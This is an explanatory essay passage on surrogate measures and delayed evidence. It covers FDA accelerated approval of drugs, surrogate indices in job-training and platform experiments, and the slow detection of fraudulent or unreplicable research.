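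A surrogate can also fail, as it did in CAST, because the treatment has effects separate from the disease process the surrogate tracks. Suppose that 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. A drug that moves half the patients from the first group to the second should cut deaths from 10% to 7%. But if the drug also raises everyone's risk by five percentage points through another route, deaths rise to 12%, even though the heart recordings look just as good as they would if the drug were safe.

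Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) argue in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that surrogates predict a treatment's benefits but not its risks. They cite Avastin, a drug that at first appeared to delay the growth of advanced breast cancer but did not lengthen patients' lives, in part because more of them died from the treatment.

Some surrogates have a much better record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, accepts a fall in LDL cholesterol as evidence that a drug lowers the risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, and will grant full approval on that basis. It does so because large trials tracked both cholesterol and heart attacks, and found that patients whose cholesterol fell on treatment also had fewer heart attacks. The correlation between high cholesterol and heart attacks would not have been enough on its own, just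 as correlation was not enough for extra heartbeats. Trials of HIV drugs provided the same kind of support for using viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, as a surrogate.

### Accelerated approval

Most new treatments have no such record. During the AIDS crisis, patients were dying while drugs that might have helped them went through long trials. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions. The FDA may approve such a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, meaning an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive. The company must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw approval for that use.

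The rule allows doctors to act before the outcome is known, on condition that someone later measures it and the FDA can withdraw the approval. It depends heavily on how the FDA interprets "reasonably likely". In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which the body makes almost none of the protein dystrophin. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, key FDA staff thought that dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. In the trials it stayed below 1%. The company did not produce confirmatory results by the deadline and has continued to sell the drug.

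Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The usual surrogates are progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Both are only weakly to moderately associated with how long or how well patients live.

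### What the confirmatory trials found

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one type of cancer, after more than five years. In 20 (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown longer survival or better quality of life. The other 26 were 19 that showed no such benefit and 7 without results, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

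The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions came without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Many confirmatory trials had measured only another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found for approvals from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on survival and 28 on tumour growth or shrinkage. The other went ahead despite a negative trial. Relying on surrogates is partly defensible because, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a real gain in survival.

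Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 and found a median of 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Negative trial results could take much longer to become public. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports gaps of 12 to 113 months between approval and the first public news of a negative trial for four cancer uses that companies or the FDA eventually withdrew.

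In Tibau and colleagues' study, among approvals that were converted to regular approval, drugs with a proven survival benefit also tended to convert sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest. A large benefit shows up in a trial earlier than a small one, and a company with a good drug has reason to finish its trials quickly. A doctor can therefore treat a long wait for results as weak evidence against a drug.

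Researchers disagree on whether confirmation is getting faster. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. An analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that both times fell, and that the time to regular approval went from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. The two analyses cover different sets of drugs. If the second analysis groups drugs by when they were first approved, its later figure is probably too low, because a drug approved in 2022 can be included in the average only if its confirmatory trial has already finished.

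### The 2022 reform

In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. That December, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval and to set conditions for its progress, including enrolment targets. Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

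The timing of the trial matters because patients have little reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose trials had begun before accelerated approval reached regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Some of that gap may arise because companies that start trials early are better organised or have more promising drugs, so the reform may save less time than the full gap.

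FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, defines a confirmatory trial as underway when it has a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date credible, and at least some enrolled patients. The FDA generally intends to refuse accelerated approval until a trial meets these conditions, with possible exceptions for some rare diseases. A separate draft from December 2024 covers the pathway as a whole, and Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May 2026 that the agency had still not finalized it.

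The FDA has used the faster withdrawal procedure in one contested case, withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in seven months. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that under the earlier procedure, the agency took 11 months to withdraw Avastin for breast cancer over its maker's objections, and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth.

The stricter rule on trials is harder on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. A company in that position can't begin the trial until the drug is approved, but the FDA may refuse approval because the trial has not begun. Stealth won accelerated approval in September 2025, with trial enrolment due to start early the next year.

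Most surrogate-based approvals of cancer drugs fall outside these rules. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades. Most of the FDA's decisions were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogates. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards.

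### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

Naci and colleagues estimated what patients would have lost if the FDA had waited. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and the roughly 179,000 people who took the drugs early through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 more years of life in total by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each.

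Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain in years of life. Another 41 produced none, and four shortened lives. About 45% of patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and about 30,000 people took one for a use that the FDA later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That figure was $26,000 in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer. These estimates come from a model that counts no gain where trials had no survival data, which may understate the gain, and that leaves out quality of life.

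A simplified calculation shows how the delay affects the balance. Let p be the chance that a drug works, b its yearly benefit if it does, and h its yearly harm if it does not, including side effects and the better treatments that patients passed up. Let D₁ be the time a working drug needs for confirmation and D₂ the time a failing drug stays in use. If the same number of patients take it each year, early approval does more good than harm when:

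p × b × D₁ > (1 − p) × h × D₂

In Naci and colleagues' breast cancer data, drug uses with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, and those without one took 36.4 months. Given these delays, if a drug were as likely to work as not, its benefit would have to be more than 2.2 times the possible harm to justify early approval. If failing drugs were withdrawn as quickly as good ones were confirmed to work, any benefit larger than the harm would justify it.

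Patients also differ in how they weigh the two errors. Naci and colleagues note that some people with advanced cancer would accept an unproven drug because they may not live to see the proof, while many others strongly want to know that a drug will help before they take it.

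## Predicting long-run effects in job training and online platforms

A single surrogate can miss part of what a treatment does, as the heart recordings did in CAST. A *surrogate index* reduces that risk by combining several early measurements into one prediction of the long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it on a job-training programme with nine years of data on its participants. Online platforms use the same method for product tests that last a few weeks, and can check the predictions within months.

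### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. A new experiment supplies the early measurements for treated and untreated people, but it is too recent to have long-run outcomes. Older records contain both the same early measurements and the long-run outcome, and they don't need to include data on who received the treatment.

Suppose a state randomly assigns some pupils to small classes and wants to know how many more of them will finish high school as a result. An analyst uses the records of older pupils to fit an equation that predicts graduation from reading and mathematics scores. She uses the equation to predict each child's chance of graduating from the scores of every child in the experiment, then subtracts the average prediction for the ordinary classes from the average for the small ones.

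If the equation is linear, she can do this by hand. Suppose the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If small classes raise mathematics scores by three points and reading scores by two, the predicted effect is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2, or 2.4 percentage points. The weights come from the older records, so she doesn't have to guess how much a point in reading is worth compared with a point in mathematics.

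### The assumptions behind it

Let W be the treatment (1 or 0), S the early measurements, X the characteristics recorded before treatment, and Y the long-run outcome. P is the data set a person belongs to, with P = E for the experiment. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar (|) means "among people with the same".

The experiment has to be a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures. Here Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and likewise for S:

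W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

The second assumption, *surrogacy*, applies Prentice's criterion to the whole set of early measurements, so the treatment can affect the outcome only through them:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

Finally, the relation found in the older records must still hold in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this *comparability*:

P ⊥ Y | S, X

Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this happens when unrecorded factors influence both the early and the late results. People with a lot of free time, for example, may watch more videos this week and also keep their subscriptions longer. An equation fitted to their records counts the effect of free time on subscriptions as an effect of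 viewing, so it overstates the value of any change that gets people to watch more. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method for such cases.

An analyst with only the two data sets can't test whether the assumptions hold, because neither set links the treatment to the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that such data can't contradict the independence conditions taken together.

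### A wrong prediction, worked through

Imagine a programme that pushes unemployed people to take the first job they can find. S is the number of quarters a person works in the first year and a half, and Y is the change in yearly earnings ten years later, in thousands of dollars. In the older records, each additional quarter of early work goes with $500 more a year, so the slope is 0.5. The programme raises S by 1. But to take those jobs, participants give up training that would have added $1,000 a year to their later earnings. For treated people, the outcome is therefore:

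Y = 0.5S − 1

The index predicts an effect of 0.5 × 1 = +0.5, a gain of $500 a year. The true effect is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, a loss of $500 a year. Enrolling more people narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the prediction. A second early measurement, such as months of training completed, would help if the older records contained it.

Comparability can fail in this example too. Suppose that nobody gives up any training, but early work has become less likely to lead to a good job since the older records began, and the slope has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The index still predicts a gain of $500 when the real gain is $100. This error grows with the programme's effect on S, so it is small for a treatment that barely changes the early measurements.

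### The test on California's GAIN programme

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Riverside County encouraged people to take any job, while other sites put more effort into training. Riverside's trial had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over the following nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249.

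Athey and colleagues asked whether an analyst could have predicted these effects from early results. They set aside Riverside's long-run outcomes and fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had been in the programme there. The early measurements were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table gives the predicted effect on employment in percentage points, next to a naive estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

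| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice too high. Riverside's programme had a large effect at first that later declined, and the index used people's histories in the other counties to estimate how far early employment carries over into later years. For earnings, the index predicted $239 a quarter from the same data. The index was also more precise than the nine-year measurement, because it leaves out variation in later employment that the early measurements can't explain.

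The test was easier than a real forecast in three ways. The nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. Athey and colleagues also knew the right answer. An evaluator with data from only the first three quarters would have predicted 4.2 points, with no way to know that waiting nine more months would bring the estimate closer. Finally, the counties that supplied the equation ran their trials at about the same time as Riverside, so their nine-year records did not exist when Riverside's first six quarters ended, and only a later programme could have used them to avoid the wait.

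Because the full records exist, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy clearly failed with one quarter of early data, but with six quarters they found no significant sign that the programme had a separate effect. Comparability did fail with six quarters. The employment rate over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records. If that shortfall was the same in the programme and control groups, it cancels out of the difference between their averages, which may be why the prediction was still good.

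The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect on employment from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that evaluators of new training programmes could use one with a known record.

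### Google's experiments with advertising

Online platforms have far more experiments to learn from. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows some users a changed version of its product and compares them with users who see the usual one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, although the companies care most about results over quarters or years.

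Advertising is one case where two weeks may be too short. If a search engine shows 10% more ads and users click on each ad as often as before, clicks rise by 10%. But users who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. If users end up clicking on each ad 12% less often, total clicks settle at 1.10 × 0.88, or about 97% of the original level.

Google's researchers called this learned avoidance *ads blindness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated it from the immediate effect of a change. They showed one group the changed ads for weeks or months while a second group saw the usual ads, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had experienced earlier. This design gives no answer until the treatment has ended, so they added another group, drawn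 afresh each day from users who normally saw the usual ads, and showed it the changed ads for that day only. By comparing this group each day with the one that had seen the changed ads all along, the researchers could follow the learning as it happened.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that users' willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. Good ads made users more willing to click. Google used these findings to build a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measurements, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The model had only a few data points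 to learn from, because each one required a study of about three months.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment at another search engine that had a different result. The company moved 17% of the most prominent ads to the side of the page for half of its users. These users gradually used the search engine less, and the decline persisted. The two findings are compatible if the ads that moved were useful, but together they show that fewer ads are not always better in the long run.

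### Facebook's notifications and other reversals

Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which it sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. A company that ran only a normal two-week test would probably have dropped the change.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes similar reversals when platforms changed how much weight they gave to the quality of posts and videos. The table includes two of these reversals and a case from Pinterest in which the effect shrank but kept its sign.

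| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

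Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that such reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates them because they make good stories. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But the evidence on both sides is selective. Long experiments are expensive, so companies keep them for major changes, and teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large.

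Effects change in size over time more often than they change in sign. The experts estimated that the effect of a new ranking system on daily use can take about a month to reach half of its final size. If the effect follows a curve like the one Google found, a two-week test would measure only about 28% of the final effect. In an experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

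### Netflix's check on 200 past experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined how often Netflix would have made the right decision by relying on an index. In the 200 tests, Netflix compared its usual algorithms for choosing what to show each member with 1,098 changed versions. The index used a member's activity in the first 14 days to predict average daily activity over 63 days.

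The index and the 63-day measurement gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted no significant effect would have been right about 79% of the time. How well the index picked versions worth launching is more informative. Of the versions it would have launched, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the versions with such a benefit. None of the versions it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

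Faster testing may more than make up for missing a third of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 50% more tests to make up for the missed improvements, while a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many tests. Similarly, in the worked example of the reading courses, a weak proxy gave better results because it allowed more rounds. The benefit depends on the company having enough good ideas to test and on the gains adding up.

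Sixty-three days is also a short period for measuring a long-run outcome. The first 14 days make up 22% of the period that the index had to predict, and many subscriptions last for years. The result supports using two weeks of data in place of two months for this kind of change, but it doesn't show that two weeks of data can predict outcomes over two years.

Netflix later compared launch rules directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests to estimate how much the company would have gained in total under each rule. A new combination of early measurements did better than the existing one. Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

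### Learning from past experiments instead of past users

A company with many completed experiments can avoid some of the index's assumptions. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) propose a method that treats each past experiment, rather than each user, as one data point. The method estimates how an experiment's early effects relate to its later effect, using only the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one.

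In the job example, suppose the state had already tried several programmes that rushed people into work, and that each had raised early employment by one quarter and lowered later earnings by $500. The new method would correctly predict a loss, because the past effects already include the earnings people lost by missing training. The surrogate index would still predict a gain.

Hartog and colleagues used the first 20 days of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict treatment effects on day 55. Treatment effects changed over time differently from the control groups' average outcomes (p = 0.000023), which should not happen if surrogacy and comparability both hold and the relations are linear. Their method improved on simplified versions of the surrogate index that used only group averages, but they could not compare it with the full index because they had no data on individual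 users.

Chance differences between groups can also distort the results of this approach. If a treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look good. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this is why fake experiments, made by shuffling users between groups, show a strong relation between early and late "effects" without any treatment. In their theory, Hartog and colleagues assume groups so large that this noise is negligible. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

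The larger obstacle is a shortage of past experiments. Few platforms have run enough long ones, and no education ministry has 196 completed preschool trials that measured participants' earnings at age 40. For most product decisions, the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop struggled to find a better predictor of the long-run outcome than its early value. They mostly judged a predictor by whether it would lead to the same decision as the long-run result, which is a lower standard than estimating the size of the effect correctly. Even the naive estimate for GAIN would have met this standard, since it had the correct sign.

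### Retention and benefit to users

Most of these experiments measure what matters to the company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *engagement*, such as clicks and watch time, from *retention*, whether people keep choosing to use the platform. Retention takes longer to observe and is harder to raise with a misleading headline, but people can use an app every day for years while wishing they didn't. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines value to users by their considered, forward-looking preferences, and suggests that platforms could ask people about these directly.

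Meta presented the result of the notification experiment as a gain in satisfaction as well as use, but the reversal Sigerson and colleagues report is in time spent. More time on Facebook after a year is good evidence that the change helped the business, but weaker evidence that users were better off.

Well-being can be measured directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Averages can also hide harm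 to a few people. For example, a feed full of diet videos may not affect most users but may hurt someone with an eating disorder.

There would therefore be very little data for training an index to predict well-being, while data on retention exist for every user. This gives companies a practical reason, as well as a commercial one, to use the retention index. Google's reduction in mobile ads suggests that the two aims often agree, but when they conflict, an accurate retention index will give higher scores to changes that improve retention at the expense of well-being.

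### What happens when teams optimise for the index

An index that predicted well across past experiments can fail once people start designing products to raise it. An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a platform where engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending every user a notification on the seventh day. Users would then return because of the notification, not because they liked the product as in the earlier data, so the 7-day figure could stop predicting the 60-day one.

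Even a very small share of bad changes can cause trouble. Suppose a company has 100 possible changes. Ninety-five make the product more interesting, raise early clicks by up to 2 units, and improve the long-run outcome by half as much. The other five are clickbait, which raises clicks by 3 units and lowers the long-run outcome by 0.5. An index that predicts the long-run effect as half the effect on clicks gets the direction right for 95 of the 100 changes. But the five changes with the highest predictions are all clickbait. If the company launches those five, it expects a long-run gain of 1.5 from each and gets a loss of 0.5.

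Checking past tests won't reveal this problem if teams designed those tests before the index became their target. Adding measurements helps somewhat. Athey and colleagues describe a seller who judges advertisements by clicks and is fooled by clickbait. They suggest also measuring the time people then spend on the website. A team can learn to raise that figure too, though it takes more effort. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to score how reliable a proxy is and to find groups of users for whom it fails.

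Optimising against an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a field test in which a company used an index of 18-month revenue to decide which customers to target. Its rule performed much like one based on the revenue customers eventually brought in, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. A rule based only on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. This was mild optimisation, because the company was choosing who should receive a treatment, while a product team can keep inventing treatments until one scores well on the index.

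The experts' main advice was to keep running some long experiments, since nobody can validate an index without them. Netflix can repeat its check every two months and refit the equation if the relation has changed. An agency that uses an index to predict nine-year employment has to wait nine years to find out whether the index still works for its latest programmes.

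## Unsound research that takes years to detect

An agency that relies on a surrogate index at least knows when its long-run data will arrive, but most published research has no set date by which anyone will learn whether it is sound. People find out only if someone repeats the work or examines the data closely, and usually nobody has a duty to do either. Universities and funders can't wait for that, so they hire scientists and award grants largely on the basis of publications and citations, which they can count within months or a few years.

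### The amyloid paper of 2006

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-β, and according to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up triggers the disease. In March 2006, *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues that seemed to identify a harmful form. They reported isolating an assembly of amyloid-β, Aβ∗56, from the brains of mice with impaired memory. Young rats injected with it did worse on a memory test.

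Ashe won the Potamkin Prize, a leading award for dementia research, the same year, and Lesné went on to run his own laboratory at the University of Minnesota. By 2022 about 2,300 articles had cited the paper, and only four other reports of basic Alzheimer's research published since 2006 had been cited more. Annual funding from the US National Institutes of Health for work on this general kind of amyloid assembly grew from almost nothing to $287 million in 2021, though other groups were also studying such assemblies, so the paper can't account for all of the growth.

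The evidence against the paper was in its figures. Many were Western blots, images that show proteins sorted by weight as dark bands. A band's position indicates the protein's weight and its darkness indicates the quantity, so copying or erasing a band changes the finding. Piller (2022) reports in *Blots on a Field?* that an attorney investigating an experimental Alzheimer's drug paid the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag $18,000 to examine published images about the drug and the science behind it. While doing similar work, Schrag studied posts on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Anonymous users there had pointed out signs of manipulation in a 2016 paper by Lesné in late 2021, according to the timeline in Editage's *Image fabrication controversy in Alzheimer’s research threatens a fundamental hypothesis*. Schrag and others then found similar signs in older papers,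 including the 2006 paper.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in July 2022 and retracted it in mid-2024. The *Retraction Note* (2024) describes splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and says the data cannot be verified from the original records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one did not reply. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that Ashe agreed reluctantly because she had asked for a correction instead and had since published follow-up work that she regarded as new proof.

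Nearly sixteen of those eighteen years passed before anyone raised the problem with the journal. Unlike a preschool child's adult earnings, which nobody can observe early, the figures were available for any reader to enlarge in 2006. But peer reviewers mostly assume that images are genuine, and nobody was paid to check. A laboratory that fails to find a reported protein may also blame its own technique, and journal editors are seldom eager to publish the failure. Even after the retraction, related papers took time to be withdrawn. Ars Technica's *What’s the deal with Alzheimer’s disease and amyloid?* (2026) reports that another journal withdrew a 2011 paper in March 2026 over an image that appeared to duplicate one from the 2006 paper.

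The retraction removes the original evidence that Aβ∗56 impairs memory. It does much less to weaken the amyloid hypothesis, which is older than the paper and has independent support, most importantly from families whose inherited mutations alter the production of amyloid-β and cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Selkoe and Cummings argue in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* that the 2006 data play no part in recent research or in the development of current treatments. Selkoe has long championed the hypothesis, but even Ashe's account is compatible with his on this point. She wrote in a comment for Alzforum that her laboratories still regularly detect Aβ∗56 in some mice, and that current drugs target a different type of amyloid assembly. If she is right, the modest results of those drugs are not evidence for or against her paper.

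### How long retractions take

A delay of eighteen years is unusual. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) measured the time from publication to retraction for 2,047 articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* reports that the same team had analysed the causes of these retractions a year earlier, attributing 43.4% to fraud or suspected fraud and 21.3% to error.

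| Reason for retraction | Mean months from publication |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 46.8 |
| Suspected fraud | 29.4 |
| Duplicate publication | 26.6 |
| Plagiarism | 26.0 |
| Scientific error | 26.0 |
| All retractions | 32.9 |

Scientists often report their own honest mistakes, but those who invent data have strong reason to hide it. An earlier study summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* found a similar gap, with retraction taking a mean of 2.0 years for mistakes and 3.3 for misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* gives more recent medians of 13 months for data errors and 18 for misconduct. Medians are lower than means here because very late retractions pull the mean up, and 18% of the rheumatology papers took more than five years to be retracted.

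Old frauds tend to be discovered in groups. Steen and colleagues counted 241 papers retracted for fraud or suspected fraud at least five years after publication, and only 25 came from authors with a single retraction. Once investigators find one bad paper, they go back through the author's earlier work. A fabricated paper by someone who never attracts suspicion may stay in the literature.

It is hard to tell whether detection has become faster. In the PubMed data, papers published after 2002 took an average of 24 months to be retracted, and older ones took 50. But the search ended in May 2012, so the later average leaves out the slow cases, and the figure for recent drug approvals probably does too. When Steen and colleagues sorted the papers by year of retraction instead, the mean delay rose slightly, from 29.6 months before 2003 to 33.8 months afterwards. In rheumatology, the median delay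 stayed roughly level from 2000 to 2023.

### Unsound work that nobody retracts

All these averages leave out papers that should have been retracted and never were. From 1973 to 2011, journals retracted 890 of 21.2 million articles for fraud, or one in about 23,800. Steen and colleagues cite a survey of 125 corresponding authors in major medical journals, in which five (4%) had discovered fraudulent data in their own article after publication. That is almost a thousand times the retraction rate. The survey is tiny and the true ratio could be far lower, but no plausible correction would bring the two rates close together.

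Fraud accounts for less of the problem than weak methods do. Without breaking any rules, a team can test too few people, try several analyses and publish the one that gave the result they wanted. The finding may be false, and the only way to find out is to repeat the study. Even if the repeat study doesn't find the same result, journals don't normally retract the original paper for that reason.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, replicated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. The replicating teams used the original materials where they could, consulted the original authors and generally chose samples large enough to detect the reported effect. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications, and the average effect in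 the replications was about half as large as in the originals. A failed replication doesn't prove the first result false, since the second team may have tested different people or made its own mistakes, but such differences should not halve the average effect across 100 studies.

Experiments in laboratory biology have proved harder even to repeat. The team behind the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but after eight years had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. No original paper described its methods fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the authors for details, and many authors gave little help. In the completed replications, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original.

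Such results seem to have little influence on a paper's reputation. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, compared papers from several large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of a failed finding mentioned the failure. Perhaps surprising claims attract more attention and are also less likely to be true, in which case a high citation count can be a sign that a paper is less sound.

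### How rewards for output can spread weak methods

Nobody has to cheat for this to get worse. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete for survival. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer studies, and the chance that a laboratory tests a new hypothesis in a given round is:

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

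Effort also protects against false positives. If W is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, the chance of "detecting" one that isn't is:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

The simulation starts with W at 0.8 and e at 75, which gives the conventional false-positive rate of 5%. One hypothesis in ten is true. The table shows what these equations imply over 1,000 rounds for a laboratory at the starting level of effort and for one at the minimum.

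| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 625 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 50 | 80 |
| False positives | 28 | 600 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

Laboratories earn credit for positive results, and the careless laboratory has almost nine times as many as the careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, but a reader can't tell them apart from the 600 false ones.

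In each round of the simulation, one of the older laboratories closes and a productive one founds a replacement. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods with small random changes, much as a successful professor's students carry the professor's habits into their own careers. Although no laboratory decides to lower its standards, careful ones found fewer new laboratories, and over many generations effort falls to the minimum.

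Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's work, and made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times as large as the credit for a new finding. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. A careless laboratory that escapes replication still publishes more than any careful one, so its methods spread.

The numbers assume that only one hypothesis in ten is true. If half are true, 45% of the careless laboratory's positive results are false instead of 88%. The model also leaves out that real hiring committees read some of the papers they count. But it fits the historical evidence on statistical power. Methodologists have complained since the early 1960s that studies in psychology and related fields are too small, yet Smaldino and McElreath found, from 44 reviews of statistical power published over the following fifty years, that the average chance of detecting a small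 effect was 24% and had not clearly improved.

### Checks that give an earlier answer

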